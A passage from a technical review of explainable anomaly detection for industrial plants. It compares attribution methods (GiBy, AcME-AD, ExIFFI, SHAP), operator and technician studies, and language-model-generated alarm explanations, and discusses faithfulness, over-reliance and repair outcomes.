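Venugopalan and Adepu have since tried GiBy, a detector that needs no separate explanation method. For each sensor, it stores the lowest and highest normal readings under every combination of nearby valve and pump states. The level sensor LIT-101 is next to a valve with three states and a pump with two, so it has six ranges for the level and six more for the change from one second to the next. An alarm message gives the sensor, the state of the valve and pump, and the limit the reading broke. Checking a sensor and producing this message takes less than a millisecond.

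GiBy reportedly detected 33 of 42 manipulations. Its message states the rule that set off the alarm, so the explanation always matches the detector's reasoning, but it doesn't establish which device is at fault. When an attacker opened valve MV-101, the alarm came from the readings of sensor LIT-101, which was working correctly. The message includes the valve's state, but the operator still has to decide whether the sensor, the valve or the pump is at fault.

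### AcME-AD and the cooling-water fault

AcME-AD, the method that moves one input at a time through its observed range, can be checked against a known fault. Zaccaria and colleagues combine four measurements for each input, all between 0 and 1:

- **$D$:** the largest difference in the anomaly score that moving the input can produce.
- **$R$:** how far the actual score is above the lowest score that the input can produce, as a share of the possible range.
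- **$C$:** 1 if moving the input can turn the alarm off, and 0 if it can't.
- **$Q$:** how small a move is enough to turn the alarm off.

With the default weights, the input's importance is

$$I = 0.3D + 0.3C + 0.2Q + 0.2R$$

Suppose the score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.6, and changing one input can move the score from 0.4 to 0.9. Then $D$ is 0.5, $R$ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and $C$ is 1. If a fairly small change is enough to turn off the alarm, $Q$ might be 0.7, and the importance is 0.75. An input that can't turn off the alarm by itself has $C$ and $Q$ equal to 0, so its importance is at most 0.5. This could be a disadvantage when a fault disturbs several readings at once and correcting just one of them isn't enough.

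Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on 70 normal Tennessee Eastman runs and three with the cooling-water fault. They treated the separator temperature as the correct answer. They ranked the inputs for each alarm, then counted how often each input came first, second and so on. The separator temperature was often first or second, but reactor pressure ranked higher overall.

Reactor pressure affects separator temperature through just one other variable. Zaccaria and colleagues suggest that the detector, an isolation forest, may be using this connection. If so, the explanation describes the detector correctly but sends the operator to the reactor. They note that AcME-AD explains a model's predictions, not the physical process, so an apparent mistake may come from the model. The separator temperature is itself only a symptom of the unsteady cooling water.

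### Explanations of packaging machines

Zaccaria and colleagues also applied AcME-AD to data from a packaging machine, where each row summarises an hour of operation and no faults are labelled. They compared the important features of several detectors and, with the help of experts, chose the detector whose features best matched the experts' knowledge. That detector's two most important features were the number of alarms in the hour and the number of times the machine changed state.

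This is a reasonable way to reject a detector that relies on irrelevant data. But the detector was chosen because of the match, so the match can't count as evidence that the explanations are right. The top feature is also little help to an operator, who would learn only that the hour was abnormal because the machine had raised many alarms. Specific alarms linked to known failures ranked lower.

A change that would make an anomaly score look normal may not repair the machine. For example, alarm A_012 tends to occur often when production is high, but it was unusually rare in one abnormal hour. According to AcME-AD, more A_012 alarms would have made the hour look normal. An operator can't fix the machine by causing more alarms, but could take the result as a sign of low output and look for the reason.

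### ExIFFI and the feature-selection test

Frizzo, Borsatti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transparent and Efficient Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes through ExIFFI*, studied the same cooling-water fault with a different detector, the extended isolation forest. It splits the data with slanted cuts that combine several features, instead of cutting along one feature at a time. ExIFFI scores each feature by how much it contributes to the cuts that isolate the abnormal record.

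For example, suppose a cut uses two features with weights 0.8 and 0.6 to split a group of 100 records, and leaves the record in a group of 4. The new group is 25 times smaller, so the features receive $25 \times 0.8 = 20$ and $25 \times 0.6 = 15$ points. If the cut had left the record in a group of 50, they would have received only 1.6 and 1.2. ExIFFI adds up the points over all the cuts and trees, then corrects for features the forest happened to use more often.

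In the Tennessee Eastman test, the two highest-ranked inputs were the separator temperature and the outlet temperature of the separator's cooling water. Both are better clues to a cooling-water fault than reactor pressure. ExIFFI took 0.016 seconds per alarm, compared with 3.6 seconds for AcME-AD and 112 seconds for Kernel SHAP.

To compare the methods with a number, Frizzo and colleagues used feature selection as a proxy, meaning a substitute for checking the explanations directly:

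1. Rank all the inputs by importance.
2. Remove the highest-ranked input, retrain the detector on the rest and measure how well it detects anomalies. Repeat until few inputs are left.
3. Start again with all the inputs, this time removing the lowest-ranked ones first.
4. Plot both series of results and measure the area between the two curves.

Detection quality here is average precision, which is 1 if the detector scores every anomaly above every normal record. With four inputs, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

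| Inputs removed | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The average gap is 0.46. Detection collapses when the top-ranked inputs are removed but barely changes when the bottom-ranked ones are, so the ranking identifies the inputs that detection depends on. Reversing the ranking would make the gap −0.46.

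On the Tennessee Eastman data, ExIFFI and AcME-AD scored highest and Kernel SHAP scored below zero. Frizzo and colleagues attribute the negative score to the small background sample, which they limited to 2% of the data to keep the computing time manageable. This is plausible, since Kernel SHAP and AcME-AD gave similar rankings when Zaccaria and colleagues used 10%. The negative score is therefore weak evidence against SHAP in general.

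AcME-AD in turn scored below zero on a dataset from coffee machines, where ExIFFI again did best. The task was to detect when somebody had reused a capsule or brewed without one. The 15 inputs were water-flow readings taken half a second apart, so every explanation pointed to the same flow sensor. ExIFFI gave the most weight to readings about five seconds into the brew. That could help an engineer decide when the machine should warn its user, but it doesn't locate a fault.

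Frizzo and colleagues could not run the proxy on the packaging machines, which have no labelled anomalies. On the machine that Zaccaria and colleagues had studied, ExIFFI's top feature was the share of time spent in scheduled downtime. Some flagged hours may therefore contain only a planned stop, which doesn't require an alarm. Frizzo and colleagues report that experienced operators nevertheless confirmed the rankings.

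They also use two artificial datasets to show how the proxy can mislead. In one, two separate faults each affect a different input. In the other, a single fault is visible only in the combination of two inputs. ExIFFI correctly ranked the two relevant inputs highest in both, but removing one of them halved the average precision in the first dataset and reduced it to almost zero in the second. The curves therefore depend on the mix of faults as well as on the quality of the ranking.

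Duplicate sensors cause another problem. If two gauges measure the same tank, a detector can often work with only one of them, so removing the more important gauge would hardly change the result, even if the explanation had ranked it correctly.

### Cold rolling

A cold-rolling mill thins a strip of steel by passing it through several stands, each with its own rolls and motor. In *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process* (2024), Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues simulated a four-stand mill described by 42 variables. About 3% of the 20,000 records contained one of four faults: too much roll friction, an inefficient bearing, an inefficient motor or thinning divided abnormally among the stands.

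They combined eight detectors with SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change that would make a record normal. They tested each method with two settings, giving 48 combinations, and evaluated them on four metrics.

**Faithfulness** measures whether the attributions predict what the detector does. The test replaces 20 randomly chosen inputs with reference values and records how far the anomaly score falls. It then adds up the attributions of those 20 inputs. After 100 repetitions, the faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

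$$\mu_F = \operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_S)\Bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the set of replaced inputs and $x_S$ is the record after replacement. A value of 1 means that larger totals always go with proportionally larger falls.

**Stability** is the largest change in a record's explanation, relative to the change in the record, across ten slightly altered copies. Lower values are better.

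**Compactness** shows whether the attribution is concentrated on a few inputs. If $p_i$ is input $i$'s share of the total, ignoring signs, the measure is

$$\mu_C = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is 0 if one input has the entire attribution, 0.69 if two inputs have half each, and about 3.7 if all 42 have equal shares.

**Computing time** is the number of seconds needed for one explanation.

SHAP had the highest faithfulness with all eight detectors and was the most stable with most of them. Reducing its background data from 100 records to 20 saved time without making it less faithful. LIME did reasonably well on tree-based detectors but poorly on autoencoders, and the counterfactual explanations were slow and unstable.

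However, the faithfulness test favours SHAP. It checks whether the attributions add up to the effect of replacing a group of inputs, which is almost exactly what Kernel SHAP's regression fits. LIME instead fits the score close to the record. Jakubowski and colleagues turned the counterfactuals into attributions by taking the difference between the original and altered readings, which doesn't measure the score. SHAP's win shows that it is the best of the three at predicting the effect of replacing many inputs at once. Its advantage in stability doesn't depend on the similarity between the test and its regression.

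Most of the explanations were spread over many inputs. SHAP with an autoencoder gave more compact explanations for motor faults, which affected only one variable in the simulation. An operator could act on such an explanation if it identified the right motor. Jakubowski and colleagues didn't report how often it did, and none of their four metrics measures this.

### A faithful explanation of the wrong device

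The cold-rolling results also show why faithfulness isn't enough. The autoencoder found 89% of the 37 motor faults, while the isolation forest found none. Jakubowski and colleagues explained every anomaly in the validation data, apparently including those a detector had missed. SHAP was still the most faithful method for the isolation forest, but a faithful explanation of a score that didn't respond to a broken motor is unlikely to help an operator find the fault.

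The opposite can happen too. Suppose that valve MV-101 sticks, and that the detector's score depends only on the flow meter next to it, FIT-101:

| Explanation | Describes the detector correctly | Detection holds with this input alone | Names the faulty device |
|---|---|---|---|
| "FIT-101" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "MV-101" | No | No | Yes |

An explanation that names the flow meter gets full marks on both the faithfulness test and the feature-selection proxy, and one that names the valve fails both, even though the meter is working correctly and the crew should repair the valve. A team that chose its explanation method by these scores alone would choose the one that names the flow meter.

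Engineers still need both kinds of test, because together the results show what to fix. If an explanation is faithful but names the wrong device, they need a different detector or a way to trace the flow reading back to the valve, such as the plant's drawings. A better attribution method won't help. If the explanation is unfaithful, they should check the method, its background data and the number of samples. Even if it names the right device, that may be luck, and the next explanation may be wrong.

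Checking explanations against known faults can mislead when the test covers only one fault. In the test on the cooling-water fault, software that always output "separator temperature" would have scored 100%. A useful test needs many faults in different places. The comparison by Fung and colleagues was of this kind, and the top-ranked device was often the wrong one.

The cold-rolling simulator would suit such a test because researchers can choose the fault and the stand where it occurs. They could add up the attributions for each stand's force, torque, speed and motor current, and count how often the faulty stand has the highest total. They could then check whether the pattern within that stand distinguishes a bad bearing from a weak motor, since a maintenance crew needs to know both the stand and the fault before it stops the mill.

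## Tests with operators and technicians

An explanation that names the right device is useful only if somebody understands it, believes it and acts on it. Suppose valve MV-101 sticks in SWaT, the Singapore water plant, and the control room has a new display that ranks the devices that may be at fault. Researchers could ask whether operators like the display (preference), whether they can say correctly what it means (understanding), or whether they find the stuck valve faster or more often with it (diagnosis). They could also check whether the plant has shorter stoppages and fewer needless repairs (plant results).

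A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. An operator can like a ranking and fully understand it, yet still send a crew to a level sensor that works. Finding a fault an hour sooner may barely shorten the downtime if the crew then waits three days for a spare part.

### Five explanations at a power station

Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, asked the people who would use such a display. They built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of the Boxberg power station in Germany, which the company LEAG runs. An autoencoder scores each section of the plant for anomalies, and the dashboard explains an anomaly in five ways:

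| Kind of explanation | What the operator sees | Operators' response |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Earlier anomalies with a similar pattern of errors | Helpful, especially if somebody has already found the cause |
| Feature importance | Each signal's share of the total error, as a ring chart | Highest rating from all five operators |
| Counterfactual | The actual trend of a signal next to the expected one | Mostly "absolutely helpful" |
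| Context | The conventional alarms that sounded at the same time | Very to extremely useful |
| Plain language | A short paragraph that summarises the rest | Not rated, because the team added it after the interviews |

The researchers presented the dashboard to a group of operators on a training day in September 2023. They then interviewed five of the operators for about 15 minutes each and asked them to rate each element from 0 to 4. Some of the five worked in the control room, and others inspected and fixed problems in the plant. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years.

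All five found the dashboard very helpful because they currently have to look up a signal's normal limits in another part of the control system and search for the alarms that belong to a disturbance. They also said the ring chart would help them decide where to send a colleague. All of them wanted the AI only to raise alerts, never to intervene in the plant by itself.

The interviews also revealed a problem with device names. Boxberg labels its equipment with codes such as Q0HFC10, which stands for a system that grinds coal. Experienced operators can read these codes, but a new field operator may not know where to go, even when the ranking of devices is correct. The team therefore added a function that translates the codes.

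The operators' favourite explanation is a form of raw-error ranking. In Fung and colleagues' tests on staged attacks, the device at the top of such a list was wrong in most cases. Boxberg's faults may be easier to trace, but the five operators couldn't judge this because they weren't given a fault to diagnose. They were giving opinions about a demonstration to the people who had built it. The study is good evidence of what operators would like on their screens, but it didn't test whether they would find faults faster.

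### From a ranking to a work instruction

A counterfactual explanation can be a first step towards an instruction. In the earlier example of a falsified tank level, the average squared error across the four channels was 0.0159, above the alarm threshold of 0.0100. The level sensor read 0.40 where the detector expected 0.62. If it had read 0.62, the average would have been 0.0038, with no alarm. Correcting the pump's reading instead would have lowered the average only to 0.0134. The control system could therefore tell the operator that the alarm would clear if the level reading were normal.

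If the detector's predictions stay the same, a level of 0.47 would be enough to bring the score below the threshold, and most counterfactual methods would report that value. Dix and colleagues instead show the autoencoder's full expected value, 0.62, which needs no extra computation. This is probably better for an operator, because 0.62 is an estimate of the normal level, while 0.47 is only the point at which the alarm stops. However, the estimate isn't fully reliable, because a false reading can distort an autoencoder's expected values.

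Nobody can tell from either number what to repair, because the alarm would clear at a normal level whether the sensor, the valve or the tank is at fault. Somebody who knows the plant has to turn the statement into an instruction by adding the quick checks for each fault and explaining what follows from each result.

Past cases can supply the missing step. Dix and colleagues treat the signals' shares of the error as a fingerprint and group anomalies with similar fingerprints. In the tank example, the level sensor has 76% of the total error, the pump 16%, and the flow meter and valve 4% each. If an alarm in March had almost the same shares, and the log book shows that a technician then recalibrated LIT-101, the crew can start by checking that sensor's calibration. The researchers give the example of a clogged coal mill that somebody had found by inspection two weeks earlier.

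This approach has an advantage over a ranking, because the match can be useful even when the top-ranked device is healthy. If a stuck valve always produces its largest error on the flow meter next to it, the crew can still use the log book to trace the problem to the valve. However, failures are scarce, repair records can list the wrong part, and a new kind of fault has no past case to match. The operators also worried that colleagues might leave conflicting notes on the same anomaly, or that somebody who always clicked "object" would train the software to hide real anomalies.

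In *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues report that security practitioners also wanted explanations to connect an alert with earlier events and suggest what to do next, but some feared being misled by them.

### Text from a language model

A language model can combine the ranking, the manuals and the readings in a few sentences. Dutta (2025), in *AXIS*, a master's dissertation at the University of Glasgow, tested this on SWaT. The system works in four steps:

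1. A detector raises an alarm, and Fung and colleagues' combination of raw errors, gradient saliency and LEMNA picks the most suspicious device.
2. Software summarises how that device's readings differ from normal.
3. It searches 230 documents for the device's specification, its connections and its process stage. The collection also includes 83 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems.
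4. The language model gpt-4o-mini receives all this and writes a summary, possible causes, likely consequences and recommended measures.

Dutta compared two versions of the search. The simple one passed on whatever documents seemed relevant, while the filtered one selected them by device, process stage and likely purpose of the attack. On eight attacks, the texts received these average scores from 0 (wrong or invented) to 2 (specific and relevant):

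| What the text should get right | Simple search | Filtered search |
|---|---|---|
| The device's function in the process | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| The physical consequences | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| The attack technique | 0.75 | 1.88 |

The largest gain was in naming the attack technique, which matters more to a security team than to a mechanic. The system looks for an attack technique after every anomaly, so it would name one even if the cause were a worn valve. The descriptions of consequences, which help an operator judge how urgent the problem is, were still closer to generic than to specific with the better search. An explanation took 16 seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

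Six people with little or no experience of industrial control then saw three attacks, each explained in a different format. With only the ranking and a plant diagram, their average confidence that they understood the problem was 3.00 out of 5. With the filtered text it was 4.50, and the mental effort they reported fell from 3.50 to 2.33. The participants only rated statements about the explanations. They didn't have to identify the faulty device or choose a repair, so the ratings don't show whether they understood the problem.

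*AXIS* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrelated system with the same name. It explains an unusual stretch in a single stream of readings, so it can describe a spike or a sudden shift but can't pick out one of 51 devices. Human evaluators ranked its answers above those of competing systems on 140 questions. They compared the answers with reference texts written by another language model, so the rankings are only weak evidence of whether the system would help with repairs.

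### Replace, continue or inspect

In a milling machine, the problem is already known to be in the cutting tool, and the machinist has to decide when to change it. Chen and colleagues' tool-wear system gives the language model a much narrower job than Dutta's does. A classifier sorts the tool into one of three states of wear. Software then sets each input in turn to its average value and records how much the classifier's score changes, which gives a simple estimate of how much each input contributed.

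A fixed rule sets the action to "replace" if the wear is severe and "continue" if it isn't. If the classifier is less than 85% confident, or a second classifier gives a different result, the action is instead "review now", meaning that somebody should inspect the tool. The language model writes the report but cannot change the action.

When the language model received the full evidence and a detailed prompt, 550 of its 552 reports matched the evidence exactly, and the other two were unreadable. When it received only the wear state and the confidence, 228 of its 349 readable outputs made claims about features or trends that it had no evidence for. A plant that simply asks a chatbot to explain an alarm is closer to the second case.

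Three engineers, each with more than ten years in the industry, compared three reports for each of 100 records without knowing how each report was produced. The basic template inserted the numbers into fixed sentences. The improved template also grouped the inputs by whether they supported the diagnosis, summarised their trends and matched the wording to the urgency. The average ratings from 1 to 5 were:

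| Question | Basic template | Improved template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report show what to do next? | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Is it clear? | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| How confident would you be in the decision? | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |

The improved template achieved 59% to 77% of the language model's gain over the basic template. It runs in less than a hundredth of a second, while the language model takes ten seconds, and it can't invent anything. A workshop could get most of the benefit by organising the evidence better, so that is probably the sensible thing to try first.

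### A fluent explanation of the wrong sensor

Dutta chose the eight attacks because the top-ranked device was the right one in each. In a further test, an attacker had manipulated the chemical sensors AIT-402 and AIT-502, but the ranking put AIT-201, a healthy conductivity sensor, first. The language model wrote a confident explanation of a "minor disturbance affecting the conductivity measurement" and missed the attack. Nothing in the text would have warned an operator that anything was wrong.

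When the model received the three highest-ranked sensors instead of one, it identified the large changes in AIT-402 and AIT-502 as the main problem and dismissed the small one in AIT-201. This is encouraging, and giving a language model several candidate sensors takes almost no extra compute. But the result comes from a single attack, and both of the correct sensors happened to be in the top three. A stronger model than gpt-4o-mini might be better at spotting inconsistencies, though it still couldn't identify a sensor missing from its input.

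A well-written explanation could make a wrong attribution more convincing, but neither study tested this directly. All six of Dutta's participants gave the filtered text full marks for trustworthiness, but they saw only attacks for which the ranking was right. They were not shown the text about AIT-201, so we don't know whether they would have believed it.

In the tool-wear ratings, engineers' confidence in the decision rose from 2.98 to 3.92 as the writing improved, even though all three reports on a record contained the same facts and recommended action. The engineers didn't know the true state of the tool and had no better evidence that the diagnosis was right, so their extra confidence came from the presentation. If the classifier had been wrong, better writing could have made them more confident in a wrong decision.

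The classifier will be wrong more often in a real workshop. Its F1 score was 98.4 when the test data came from the same three tools as the training data, but 55.9 when Chen and colleagues tested it on a tool absent from the training data. A report can match the evidence perfectly and still recommend keeping a worn-out tool. The main protection is the "review now" warning, which a fixed rule triggers regardless of how confident the report sounds. The rule flagged nine of the classifier's ten errors in the first setting, and 24 of 25 on a second dataset with a different classifier.

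### A simulated control room

To find out what people do with such tools, researchers have to give them a plant to run. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, did this in Turin, with partners in Ireland, Denmark and Austria. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to operate a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Each participant dealt with three failures, for 15 to 18 minutes each:

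- The automatic pressure control on a methanol tank stops working, so the participant has to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand.
- The tank's main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a slow backup and adjust a pump in the meantime.
- A temperature control fails, and the reactor may overheat.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups with increasing support. The fourth group had an AI system that recommended actions, using a probabilistic model of causes and effects together with reinforcement learning. This differs from an attribution, because it tells the operator what to do instead of which sensor looks abnormal. After each failure, the participants rated how much the procedures had helped, with higher numbers for more help:

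| Support | First failure | Second failure | Third failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, all alarms alike | 4.14 | 4.05 | 3.62 |
| Paper procedures, alarms coloured by priority | 4.33 | 4.57 | 3.48 |
| Procedures on screen, coloured alarms | 4.23 | 4.15 | 3.32 |
| The same, plus AI recommendations | 4.26 | 3.98 | 3.10 |

The group with AI rated its procedures no higher than the other groups rated theirs, and in the second failure it rated them significantly lower than the group with paper and coloured alarms did. This is weak evidence against the AI, because some of its users relied on the recommendations and didn't open the procedures. With nine or more comparisons, a few of the differences could also be due to chance.

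Coloured alarms had a clearer effect. In the first failure, the group without them rated the display's help in telling urgent alarms from minor ones at 2.81, while the other groups rated it between 4.27 and 4.43. For most groups, the gap was similar or larger in the other two failures. However, the group without coloured alarms was rating a feature it didn't have, so a low score was almost inevitable.

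These ratings again measure preference. Amazu and colleagues also recorded reaction times, eye movements and heart rates, but left analysing performance to later work. *Managing the unexpected* uses data from the formaldehyde simulator and four support configurations to compare both behaviour and performance. It finds that some behavioural measures available while operators are working help predict how well they will respond to an alarm. A control system could use these measures to detect when an operator needs help, which is a different benefit from explaining the alarm. Most of the participants in Turin had never worked in a control room.

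### Factory workers and circuit boards

The strongest evidence that explanations can improve people's decisions comes from visual inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland 35 minutes to inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards and approve or reject each board. Twenty-eight of the pictures showed a defect, such as a missing component. The final sample was 48 workers, who averaged 13.8 years of work experience.

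Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100 for the board under inspection. Half of the experiment's design rests on what came next: a random choice determined whether a worker also got a heat map, which highlights the areas where the AI suspects a defect. The scores were identical in both groups, so any difference between them comes from the explanation. The results were:

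| Measure | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Seconds per board | 5.01 | 4.88 | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The figures imply that workers without heat maps missed about five of the 28 defects and rejected about eight good boards. Workers with heat maps missed two defects and rejected fewer than one good board, in the same time. Almost three quarters of them did better than the AI alone.

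The workers with heat maps were also better at recognising the AI's mistakes. But the AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so this finding is based on very few examples.

It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to sensor alarms. A worker can check a heat map in seconds, because the suspected defect is in the picture and a faultless board is next to it, and can see when the AI has highlighted a spot where nothing is wrong. An operator who reads "MV-101" on a screen may have to send somebody across the plant to check. A false reading can also make a healthy valve look faulty, whereas a missing component on a circuit board doesn't make the components around it look defective.

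The quality of the advice also differs. The AI at Siemens classified 195 of 200 boards correctly, while the best raw-error ranking in Fung and colleagues' tests put the right device first in 39% of detected cases. Workers had only two answers to choose from for each board, whereas a water plant has dozens of devices that could be responsible.

Like a heat map, a chart of the actual and expected trend or a vibration spectrum with the bearing's fault frequencies marked lets an operator judge the evidence directly. The Siemens result gives some reason to prefer these to a bare list of names. Senoner and colleagues also repeated the task with people recruited online who knew nothing about the boards. Heat maps improved this group's balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the workers' 7.7. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from showing people where to look.

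### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation that one should have rejected. At Siemens, explanations reduced it. Senoner and colleagues' second experiment, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, gave a less comfortable result:

| Measure | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
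| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps made radiologists more likely to accept the AI's prediction whether it was right or wrong. The radiologists still did better overall because the AI was right about 45 of the 50 images, judging by the accuracy figures. The fall from 57.7% to 50.8% is worrying, but it may be chance, since only five predictions were wrong and Senoner and colleagues don't report whether the fall is statistically significant.

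A rough calculation shows why this matters more for sensor rankings. Suppose that operators react to a suspected device exactly as the radiologists reacted to a score. When the suspicion is right, an explanation makes them 9.7 percentage points more likely to accept it. When it is wrong, the explanation makes them 6.9 points less likely to reject it. If the suspicion is right with probability $p$, the explanation helps on balance only if

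$$9.7\,p > 6.9\,(1 - p)$$

which means that $p$ has to be above 42%. An AI that is right nine times out of ten clears this easily. A ranking that is right 39% of the time does not. Operators aren't radiologists, and a needless inspection may cost less than a missed fault, so the 42% shouldn't be taken literally. But an explanation that makes people more trusting is only as good as the attribution behind it.

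Recommending the next step can make operators' work easier, but operators who only follow instructions may lose track of what the plant is doing. They will then be poorly prepared to handle a failure that the system doesn't cover.

Researchers can measure over-reliance by including deliberately wrong explanations and counting how often people follow them. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that mixed real explanations with systematically biased ones. The explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, possibly because the biased ones made participants trust the AI less. A simple test for sensor alarms would be to give technicians past faults with known causes, put a healthy device at the top of the list of likely causes for some of them, and record which device the technicians chose to inspect first.

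### Repairs and downtime

None of these studies followed an alarm through to a repair. The LEAG dashboard ran on exported data, not in the live plant. Dutta and Chen and colleagues used recorded datasets, and the plant in Turin was a simulation. The Siemens workers were experienced inspectors in a real factory, but they judged stored pictures. Senoner and colleagues expect that finding more defects early would lower a manufacturer's costs, which is likely, but they didn't measure the savings. These studies therefore don't show how many hours of downtime an explained alarm saves.

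A field trial would need a lot of faults. Suppose that repairs take four hours on average, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of three hours, and that a ranking of suspects shortens them by $\delta$, one hour. If chance decides for each alarm whether the crew sees the ranking, the number of faults needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 2 \times 7.84 \times 9 \approx 141$$

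A plant with 20 such faults a year would need 14 years to collect the 282 faults. A company with 20 similar plants could collect them in less than nine months. The crews would also have to log every inspection that found nothing wrong, because a ranking that shortens real repairs could still waste time overall if it leads crews to inspect healthy valves.
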